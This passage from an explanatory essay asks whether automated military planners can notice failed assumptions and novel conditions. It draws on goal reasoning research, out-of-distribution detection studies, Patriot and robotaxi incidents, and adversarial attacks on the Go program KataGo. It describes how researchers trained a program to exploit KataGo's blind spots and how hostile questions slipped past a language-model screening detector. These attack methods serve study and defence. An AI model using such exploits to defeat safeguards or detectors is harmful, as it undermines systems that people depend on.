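De Kleer's labels can help with part of this. At first, the garrison assumption is in every set that supports the relief, so the relief cannot succeed without it. The bridge assumption is in only one of the two sets, because the column could use the ford instead. Once the bridge is down, the ford assumption becomes load-bearing too. A program could update this ranking with each report, and with hundreds of entries it would probably do so better than a tired staff. But someone has to decide which result matters, and for a commander who needed the tanks, the bridge assumption was load-bearing from the start.

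The invasion of Iraq shows that a false assumption does little harm unless the plan depends on it. According to Military Strategy Magazine, planners wrongly assumed that a force of Iraqi exiles would help provide security, but this hardly mattered because the force had fewer than 1,000 members. General Franks's assumption that Iraqi officials and police would stay at their posts was far more dangerous, because if they left, the invaders would have to fill hundreds of thousands of jobs.

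People also find it hard to recover assumptions that a plan doesn't state. The same article uses public statements and leaked documents to list seven assumptions that the American strategy for Afghanistan in 2009 appeared to require, including lasting support from the American public and full cooperation from Pakistan. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported four assumptions that the administration had actually used. These overlapped with the seven on the Afghan government and Pakistan, but the seven did not include one of Woodward's four, that the Afghan army and police could hold what American troops had gained. Woodward also wrote that nothing in the administration's own review suggested that any of the four was likely to be true. If he is right, officials had found the weak assumptions and went ahead anyway, and no method of listing assumptions could have prevented that.

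### When events contradict the plan

A signpost is useful only if someone monitors it. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha built ARTUE, a program that monitors its own plan and can change its objective when events don't go as expected (*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, 2010). They tested it in the TAO Sandbox, which *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) describes as a simulator that navy officers use for training.

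In one scenario, ARTUE controls a warship whose task is to identify nearby ships. As Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, explains the method, the planner produces a list of actions together with the state of affairs that it expects after each one. The program then works through four steps:

1. It compares what its sensors report with what the plan predicted. The plan did not predict an attack on a ship, so an attack is a discrepancy.
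2. It looks for an event that would explain the discrepancy, such as the presence of a hidden submarine.
3. It forms a new goal from that explanation, which is to find and destroy the submarine.
4. It decides which of its goals comes first and sends that goal to the planner.

The first step differs from statistical novelty detection, which identifies data unlike the training data. Even an ordinary observation can be a discrepancy if the plan predicted something else. For example, an empty riverbed would be a discrepancy if the plan predicted 50 soldiers there.

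The second step is abduction. In Aha's formal description, the explanation is limited to events that the program's model already includes. A hidden submarine, for example, is an explanation that the program's designers gave it. The model doesn't have to be complete or correct, however, and Aha cites later work in which programs learn from surprises by revising their starting assumptions, or their models of how other parties behave, and using the revised version to interpret similar events.

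The designers of ARTUE also wrote the rules that turn explanations into goals, and set the urgency of each kind of goal in advance. This is a reasonable way to build a ship's controller, but it means the program changes its objective only in ways that a person anticipated.

Aha recommends the approach mainly for vehicles that operators cannot always contact. An unmanned submarine may be out of contact for weeks, with only a poor sonar picture of fishing nets, mines and other vessels. A human commander often cannot change the submarine's goals during that time, so they stay fixed unless the machine can revise them itself.

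Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well and that every component contributed to the result. In *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues (2017) describe a program that flies drones in simulated combat, using missiles with a range of about 50 kilometres. They report that it did significantly better than a program that followed an expert's script, and that it did worse when they removed any of its parts.

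McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, are not convinced by this kind of evidence. They point out that an engine built with a carburettor runs badly without it, but other engines run well on fuel injection. They argue that a good planner doesn't need a separate component for reasoning about goals, and they tested a planner whose only goal is to keep costs low.

In the test, a navy ship protects four cargo ships against one to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The ship can detect a submarine only in a neighbouring square. The penalties are 1 point for each move, 10 for a hit on the navy ship, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship, 40 for losing the navy ship and 80 for losing a cargo ship. Before each move, the planner generates 30 versions of the situation that fit what the ship has observed, with the submarines in different places. It looks five moves ahead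 in each version and picks the action with the lowest average penalty.

Suppose that in three of the 30 versions a submarine is about to hit a cargo ship, and the defending ship could prevent it by moving. Staying put would lose an average of 2 points (3 × 20 ÷ 30), while moving would lose 1, so the defending ship moves. If the danger appeared in only one version, staying would lose about 0.7 points, so it would stay. The ship therefore guards against submarines it has never detected. McKenney and Ruml found that it patrolled, although nobody had programmed it to.

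The researchers ran each method three times on 200 random maps, for 30 turns per run. The planner did better on average than a ship that followed a fixed patrol and one that also moved to protect any cargo ship under attack nearby. Only a version that could see every submarine did better than the planner. Most of the improvement came from planning across many possible situations, since even a version that never updated its estimates about the submarines did much better than the patrols.

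The planner also relied on the false assumption that an enemy submarine would choose a cargo ship at random and hunt that ship until it sank. The submarines actually switched to whichever ship they could intercept sooner. The planner still did well, which is mildly encouraging for machine planners. However, the mistake was small, because the planner had the right list of things a submarine could do and was wrong only about how a submarine would choose among them.

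McKenney and Ruml claim that their method works as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they did not test it against ARTUE. They compared it with simpler methods that resemble the ones ARTUE had beaten. Their result shows that planning across possible situations can produce sensible changes of purpose, but it doesn't establish which design is better.

For unanticipated moves, the choice between the two designs may not matter much. If an aircraft bombed a cargo ship, none of the 30 versions would contain an aircraft, and ARTUE's list of explanations wouldn't include one unless a designer had added it. Either program could detect that something didn't fit but, like the fire officer in the burning house, would need a safe action to take while someone worked out what had happened.

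### Can language models find the missing assumption?

McCarthy wanted programmers to write common sense in formal logic so that machines could reason with it. Language models have largely removed the need for this, because the text they learned from contains much common sense about boats and bridges. An officer who asks a language model what might stop a column from crossing a bridge will get a long list in seconds, probably including some obstacles the staff had overlooked. Unlike de Kleer's system, the model does not need anyone to enter these obstacles beforehand.

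Listing obstacles when asked is easier than noticing an unstated assumption unprompted. GPT-4o's omission of Taiwan is relevant here, as are the abduction tests in which models with little or no built-in reasoning rarely dropped their first hypothesis. But both results concern identifying what might be happening, which is related to, but different from, finding a plan's weak assumptions.

A direct test would give a model a mix of complete plans and plans from which researchers had removed one necessary fact. The complete plans are needed because a model that objected to every plan would catch every flaw without helping staff identify which plans to fix. Even a model that did well on this test might misstate the assumptions behind its own plans. When an officer asks for them, the model writes new text, and the assumptions it lists may not be the ones that shaped the plan.

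Several plans may reveal more than a single plan does. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, describes how he and other planners at U.S. Forces Japan used language models in their everyday work. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks through a system called Maven, and also experimented with other companies' models. The headquarters has to prepare forces, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. The planners asked the models to organise these responsibilities into a single account of the command's roles, missions and functions.

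The models wrote tidy, defensible accounts, but each failed at a different point, usually because it made one role subordinate to another. New versions took little effort, so the planners could produce many and study where each failed. They concluded that no single account would work and advised the commander to accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions.

All the models' accounts assumed that one scheme should cover the whole command. Denzel traces this assumption to military doctrine, which has planners look for a dominant logic in every mission, and says that a model will apply doctrine neatly even where it doesn't fit. The planners found the assumption because every attempt to satisfy it failed. Comparing the plans would probably not have exposed a shared assumption that caused no visible problems, such as a mistaken belief about the enemy. People questioned the doctrine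 in this case, but a model might also have done so if the planners had asked it to, so the case doesn't show that people were needed for that step.

This is one participant's account, with no comparison group, and the plans were about the command's own organisation, with no enemy trying to upset them. The approach still seems sensible. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders several machine-written versions, with an analysis of where each one fails. He has instead seen staffs treat a coherent draft as a decision. He also argues that better data or prompts will not let an algorithm decide which objective should come first, because a commander has to answer for that choice. That may be right, but it concerns who has the authority to decide, and a machine without that authority could still be good at identifying a plan's assumptions.

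Companies that sell planning software promise more. Scale AI makes Donovan, the system used in the Taiwan exercise. Writing for the company in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say its planning agents "will be designed to" check assumptions and courses of action overnight, using thousands of simulations that model physical effects. They are describing future products and give no test results.

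Such simulations could be very useful for testing assumptions that appear in them as adjustable numbers. A program could lower the bridge's weight limit, delay the fuel trucks or thicken the fog, and report which change ruins the plan most often. But if every simulation is built on the assumption that the enemy will not shell the ford, 10,000 successful runs are no more evidence for that assumption than one. A commander might mistake the success rate for the plan's overall chance of success, when it is only the chance of success if all the shared assumptions are true.

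### Does a list of assumptions ever end?

A sceptic can object that every assumption depends on further assumptions. The relief plan assumes that the ford is shallow enough for trucks. That assumes a scout measured the depth correctly, that the scout found the right ford, and that nobody has opened a dam upstream since. No program can list every such assumption, so on this view no program can represent what its plan depends on.

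The first part of the objection is correct, but it applies equally to people. The division commander who counted on a battalion in 30 days may never have listed everything its arrival depended on. McCarthy's sensible puzzle-solver never lists the missing bridge either. If an endless regress prevented machines from planning, it would have prevented staffs from planning too. Human commanders might still have an advantage if they could bring up the next assumption when they needed it, without having stored a list. But under pressure, the chiefs at the burning oil tank could not do this until outside experts arrived.

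A partial list of assumptions can also be useful. If a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. If the staff lists five and makes sure those are true, the chance rises to about 77 percent, even though nobody has thought of the other five.

An enemy can reduce this benefit by choosing which assumption to attack. If he knows all ten and can see which five the staff has secured, he will attack one of the others, as the attacker at the river chose the marsh. The list still helps if it includes the easiest ways to wreck the plan, because the enemy then has to find a harder one. But a longer list is not always better. Denzel warns that language models will keep adding detail for as long as anyone asks, and that exhaustive plans tend to harden their assumptions. A staff with 200 machine-written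 assumptions and one night to check them needs to know which few to check first.

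## Can an automated system tell that it has left the conditions it was built for?

No staff or program can list every assumption behind a plan, so some unrecorded assumptions will fail. A machine planner would still be safer if it could detect that conditions had changed, even if it couldn't identify how, because it could then warn the staff to trust its forecasts less. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and have studied it mostly in programs that label images.

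An out-of-distribution detector compares each new observation with the training data and estimates whether both probably came from the same source, whereas ARTUE checked events against its plan.

### Three ways to measure strangeness

Almost every detector gives each observation a single score for how strange it is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more novel events but also causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers can draw random pairs of one familiar and one novel item and check whether the detector gives the novel item the higher score. The share of pairs in which it does is its ranking score (AUROC in the research literature). A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores about 50 percent.

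Suppose a camera films the river crossing at night, and a program classifies each group of men in the footage as a patrol, a supply party or a working party. Its developers trained it on thousands of labelled recordings, none of which shows an enemy raid.

The simplest detector uses the program's confidence, raising an alarm when even the most probable label has a low probability. But confidence only measures how well the evidence separates the known labels. Raiders who carry rifles and walk in single file have the features that distinguish a patrol from a supply party, so a program with no label for raiders may give "patrol" a probability of 99 percent. An ordinary supply party with an armed escort may set off the alarm because it fits both labels.

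Both mistakes are common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with the threshold set so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. On average, confidence-based scores missed more than 60 percent of the novel images. A language program that judged whether one sentence followed from another was 96 percent accurate on familiar text, but a confidence-based detector failed to flag more than 90 percent of examples from two other collections.

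Another kind of detector measures how far a new input lies from the training examples. It compares their features, the numbers a neural network computes from each input before choosing a label. However, the network learns only features that help it tell the known labels apart. Li and colleagues trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the detector's ranking score was 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The program at the crossing likewise never had to learn which army a soldier belongs to.

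Many features are also irrelevant to the novelty being detected. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose the most useful features, the ranking score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best on one collection of novel images did worse on others, so developers can't choose the right ones until they know what the novelty will be.

A detector can instead estimate how likely an input is, using a generative model trained to learn how common different inputs are, and raise an alarm when an input seems improbable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihood alone could not identify the training images or others like them. Some models assign a higher likelihood to novel images than to familiar ones.

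In a simple example from Li and colleagues, a perfect model of familiar readings is worse at detecting novel ones than a badly wrong model. Suppose familiar readings cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model rates −2 as just as strange as 2, and its ranking score is about 86 percent. A wrong model centred far below zero rates higher readings as stranger, and it scores about 92 percent. It does better only because the novel readings happen to be high. If they clustered around −2, it would score about 8 percent. A designer who has only the familiar readings cannot know whether novel ones will be high or low.

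### What can a detector learn from familiar examples?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method trained only on familiar examples can be sure of learning to detect novel events. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it, whatever the novel events turn out to be. They proved that no method can do this if the novel events can be anything.

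For example, suppose that raiders and patrols look exactly alike at the crossing at night. If one group in ten consists of raiders, the best detector never raises an alarm, and if nine in ten do, the best detector always raises one. Each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The developers' recordings of patrols are the same in both cases, so a given method produces the same detector. If that detector never raises an alarm, it will be wrong 90 percent of the time in the second case, and more recordings of patrols won't help.

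Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel events never look alike. They found that, in such cases, a standard type of neural network can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital recordings meet that condition, but there are so many possible recordings that the guarantee may be of little practical use.

The theory does support detection when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues recommend designing different detectors for different settings, since no one should expect a single detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to the ranking score. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that several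 of the negative results become positive under a looser definition of learning that lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case.

These proofs apply to anyone who learns only from familiar examples, including a sentry who has seen only patrols. A real sentry also knows that there is a war on, that the enemy wants horses and that no patrol is due before midnight. A machine could use the same information if somebody supplied it. The proofs are therefore a good reason to give a detector more than recordings of normal nights, but not a reason to think that only people can notice novelty.

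### Are the usual methods asking the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further than pointing out errors. A confidence score asks whether the program is unsure which known label to use, and a distance score asks whether the features are unusual. Neither asks whether the input came from somewhere else, and Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to these methods will cure them. They tried the popular remedies:

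- **Showing the program strange examples during training.** This improved detection on most of the test collections. But it made the program more than 10 percent less accurate on familiar objects seen in unfamiliar conditions, which is a high price for a system that has to work in smoke and rain.
- **Adding a label for "anything else".** A program learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then identified bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters or mice.
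- **Measuring how unsure the program is about its own parameters.** More training data reduces this uncertainty, even about things that the data never included, so detection can get worse as the program learns more.
- **Using a bigger model.** This helped slowly. On a difficult test, even the best possible detector based on the largest model's features would have fallen more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect ranking score.

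The diagnosis seems right, but a method can be useful without directly measuring what matters. A smoke alarm, for example, detects particles rather than fire. Whether strangeness is a good enough stand-in for novelty depends on the setting, so it has to be tested, which is difficult.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and describes its findings as complementary to theirs, because it found a fault in a test rather than in the detectors. One widely used collection of "novel" items included a class that the program had seen in training. After the researchers corrected this, the ranking score rose from 33 to 91 percent. Some apparent detection failures may therefore be caused by faulty tests.

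Tests can also make detectors look better than they are. Developers often tune a detector on some novel images, then test it on other images from the same collection. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared this with testing on a collection the detector had never seen. The table gives some of the paper's ranking scores for programs trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of labelled pictures.

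| What the developers tuned | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, unseen collection | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the most heavily tuned detector looked much better than the untuned one but was worse at spotting a new kind of novelty, because it had learned to recognise one particular collection of images. Lee and Kang found no such problem when developers chose only a single constant using a designated set of validation images. An army could easily make the mistake of tuning a detector on the surprises its own exercise team usually springs, then testing it against the same team.

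A more accurate program isn't necessarily better at detecting when it has left the conditions it was built for, either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one image classifier using 21 detection methods. On average, detection improved with accuracy up to a point and then declined.

*MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on programs that predict the properties of materials, and found that scores based on distance and density responded most strongly when the programs' predictions actually got worse. If this holds elsewhere, detectors may be most useful when a change in conditions matters most. But the researchers looked for this pattern after the fact, and materials do not try to deceive a detector, as an opponent might.

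### Why would most alarms be false?

Suppose a planner receives 10,000 observations in a week, 50 of which are novel. Its detector catches 90 percent of the novel observations and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. It will flag 45 novel observations and about 498 ordinary ones (5 percent of 9,950), so only about 8 percent of its alarms will be correct. It will also miss five novel observations without the staff knowing.

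The same arithmetic favoured the analyst who always dismissed warning signs, and an officer who has to check 12 alarms to find one real novelty will be tempted to dismiss them too. Many of the 45 real alarms won't concern the enemy, because floods and broken cameras also count as novel.

The assumed detection rate is also optimistic. The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested missed more than 60 percent of novel images at the same false-alarm rate. A detector with that miss rate would catch fewer than 20 of the 50 events, and under 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

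Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would reduce the number of false alarms to about 50, and nearly half of all alarms would then be real. A staff could also require two detectors to agree. If each has the original error rates and they make mistakes independently, both will flag about 40 of the 50 novel events and only 25 of the others. But two detectors using the same camera are unlikely to make independent mistakes, since the same patch of fog can confuse both.

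A detector that catches 90 percent of novel events may catch fewer in combat if that rate was measured on events that were not chosen to evade it. An enemy who knows roughly how the detector works can look for a move among the 10 percent that it misses, much as opponents of Go programs have looked for positions that the programs evaluate wrongly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) gives a small example from software that screens questions put to a language model. One confidence-based detector did well on clean test data, but its accuracy fell sharply on hostile and messy questions, probably because the software still assigned them high confidence.

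In the raid on the horses, the raiders would not need to be that clever, because each sighting of them could look ordinary. An enemy can also send harmless but unusual things past the camera every night until the staff stops responding to alarms. Or it can attack the detector's sources of information, as Hamas did when its drones disabled equipment on the Gaza border.

### When nothing registers the change

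Official investigations show how some deployed systems behaved when their designers' assumptions failed. The best-documented military case is the U.S. Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, this design suited a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. For example, a system that makes one such error in every 500,000 observations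 would make about two in a million.

On 22 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. In another incident, a battery mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado was lost partly because Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too wide, the rules for opening fire were not robust enough, and the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally. The UK government's accident summary also lists as a factor that the battery was operating on its own.

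In both cases, Patriot labelled a friendly aircraft as a familiar threat instead of marking it as unidentified. The crews did not catch the error. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but that this information never reached the crews' training. The crews' culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Hawley, who studied the incidents for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. He blames the operators less than the decisions that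 designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and, Hawley adds, training that included "unbriefed surprises".

No enemy caused these errors, but people can also fool a system deliberately. Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger, tells a story about this in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while a group of Marines walked around. They then challenged the Marines to reach the system without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

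The system's developers had in effect assumed that an approaching person would look like a person walking. A human sentry would probably have found a moving tree much stranger than a man on foot, but the system detected neither an intruder nor anything unusual. This is an anecdote about a prototype, and more training could presumably have covered cardboard boxes. It still shows how quickly a few people can find moves outside a system's training when they are free to look for them.

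In the war in Ukraine, Russian crews began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision programs to recognise an aeroplane. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in lorries, and the drones' cameras showed tyres on some of the bombers. The service said that drones that lost their signal had continued under AI guidance.

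The drones destroyed or damaged a number of aircraft, but this doesn't show that the software recognised them despite the tyres. Human pilots steered drones by video link, and nobody can tell whether the tyres worked without knowing whether a pilot or the software was guiding each drone when it hit. The Ukrainians also had more than a year to learn about the tyres before they attacked, so they could have trained their software on aircraft with tyres on them.

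### When a system notices but responds badly

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car Uber was developing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing.

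Fortune (2019) reports that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the software initially classified her as a vehicle. According to Streetsblog (2019), the software then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains why the switching was so harmful. Every time the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. When it labelled her unknown, it treated her as stationary. About a second before the impact, it detected that a collision was coming, but action suppression, a feature engineers had added to prevent unnecessary emergency manoeuvres, delayed the braking. The person in the driver's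 seat braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

Uber's software had no detector for situations it wasn't built to handle. But repeated changes of label are a fairly clear sign that something doesn't fit, and a rule as simple as "slow down if the label keeps changing" might have helped. The engineers had instead concentrated on false alarms. That was understandable, since a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is dangerous too, but it left the car without a cautious response when its classifications were uncertain.

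In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran into her. According to the recall notice Cruise later filed with the U.S. road safety regulator, the taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact. Designers had programmed the taxi to pull out of traffic after certain collisions, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped beneath it.

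Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. The robotaxi detected that something had gone wrong but misidentified the event, and a response designed for safety made the woman's injuries worse. An attentive human driver would probably have stopped and got out to look. Human drivers can also do worse, however, as the driver who first hit the woman did by driving away.

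These two cases suggest that a system needs more than a detector. An alarm indicates that the system's model of its surroundings may be wrong, but most of the system's possible responses depend on that same model. Neither Uber's nor Cruise's software had a response as safe as the fire officer's order to leave the burning house, although staying put would have been as safe for the Cruise car.

### Can a system simply stop?

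Waymo, another robotaxi company, does have its cars request help in uncertain situations. Fortune (2025) reports that a fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's designers had planned for this. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing.

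Asking for confirmation works well if requests are rare and someone is available to answer them. A power cut across a large part of a city violates both conditions. It darkens many traffic lights at once, and *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that one such outage also disrupted the mobile phone networks. Some robotaxis stopped before junctions with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to go around them. Waymo suspended its service.

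This was by far the best response of the cases here, because the cars detected the uncertainty and did nothing violent. But Axios points out that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could get in the way of people trying to escape or help.

Stopping may be much more dangerous in combat. A Patriot battery that held fire whenever it was unsure would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft, but it would also let through any real anti-radiation missile it was unsure about. A supply column that halts whenever the road looks unfamiliar is an easy target. An enemy who learns what makes a machine stop can also use that knowledge to stop it. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

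When its detector raises an alarm, a planner that advises a headquarters has better options than a missile battery or a car. It can keep producing plans, mark its forecasts as doubtful and suggest where to send scouts. A staff with several hours to spare can investigate a few false alarms, though probably not 500 a week. Detectors are therefore more promising in such a planner than in a weapon that has seconds to respond.

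Handing over to people only helps if they are ready to take over. Hawley complains that Patriot's designers left operators to deal with whatever the system could not handle, without working out what that would include or whether people could do it. The same fault can occur in a headquarters. If a planning system works well for months and then signals in the middle of a battle that conditions are outside those it was built for, the staff will have to take on its hardest problem after months of little practice with easier ones. The Defense Science Board proposed that Patriot crews practise with surprises they have not been told about, and this would make sense for planning staffs too.

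### What do the incident reports leave out?

Investigators study systems that failed, so their reports can't show how often similar systems handled the unexpected safely. A robotaxi that encounters something its designers never imagined and drives around it safely is seldom investigated. The reports also can't show how people would have managed in the same situations, since investigators rarely look for cases in which a human driver or crew faced a similar surprise.

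The Patriot's error rate depends on what the losses are compared with. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent, which Hawley calls unacceptable. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the two losses come to about one in 20,000. Many of those flights probably never came near a battery, however, and neither figure counts the confusing situations that crews and software handled well. Misidentification was also not limited to the software. In the same war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

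In a rare count of successes, Waymo says that its cars handled 7,000 dark traffic signals during the power cut, which suggests that stopping was the exception. But the company compiled that figure itself, and it would need to be compared with the number of junctions where cars got stuck. Fortune reported that it was unclear how many Waymo cars were on the road.

Even a thorough investigation may not fully explain a failure. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot incidents involved complicated chains of events and that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes. To learn how often a military system detects that it has left the conditions it was built for, an army would have to record the system's uncertainty and decisions continuously, even when nothing goes wrong.

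## What happens when a game-playing system meets play it was not trained on?

Games produce a result every time, including when a system handles a surprise well, whereas incident reports leave those cases out. Because the rules are fixed and wins are easy to count, researchers can repeat the same surprise thousands of times and change one condition at a time. They have done this most thoroughly with Go.

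In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

The American programmer David Wu created KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that a neural network estimates from a board position which moves are plausible and how likely each side is to win. A search then plays out the plausible moves to check those estimates. KataGo plays itself using this search, and the network learns to predict the stronger play that results. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that self-play creates its own curriculum of examples, from easy to hard.

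Self-play might seem to leave few weaknesses, since a copy of the program could win by exploiting any flaw. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a second program purely to beat KataGo. Their method had four main features:

- The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games.
- When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query this network but did not use its internal parameters.
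- The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- It began with a random network against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers switched to a later version, and eventually let KataGo search further ahead.

The attacker therefore had something no general has ever had, an almost perfect opponent model.

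The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

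They repeated the training against this patched version and got a completely different attack, which also worked on unpatched KataGo. The table shows how often the new attack beat the unpatched version.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More calculation helped KataGo, but a staff could not protect a machine planner just by giving it a faster computer.

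The attacker needed about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo. Amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. As in rock-paper-scissors, the results of two pairings do not determine the third. A program's average strength is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who has studied it.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

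Wu thinks the cause is partly a rule of thumb that the network has learned. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The rule is that an eye is usually real if the opponent holds fewer than two of the four points diagonally next to it, and false otherwise. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it has learned from ordinary groups to them. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake.

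A military planner trained by self-play could misjudge an abandoned river crossing for the same reason.

Every stone in the ring attack was a legal move that KataGo's search could have considered, so the ring was not an unanticipated move in the strict sense. KataGo had the right rules and still misjudged where the moves were leading. An opponent could therefore surprise a planner in this way even if its simulation were flawless and its action set complete.

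People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

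The attacking program adapted less well to new opponents than Pelrine did. Without further training, it won only 6.1 percent of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, partly because it still predicted the replies KataGo would have made. Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when Leela Zero searched 100,000 positions per move.

This is a problem for both sides of the dispute about commanders. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before a machine found it. But a person who had seen the idea could then use it against opponents the machine had never played, and with much more success.

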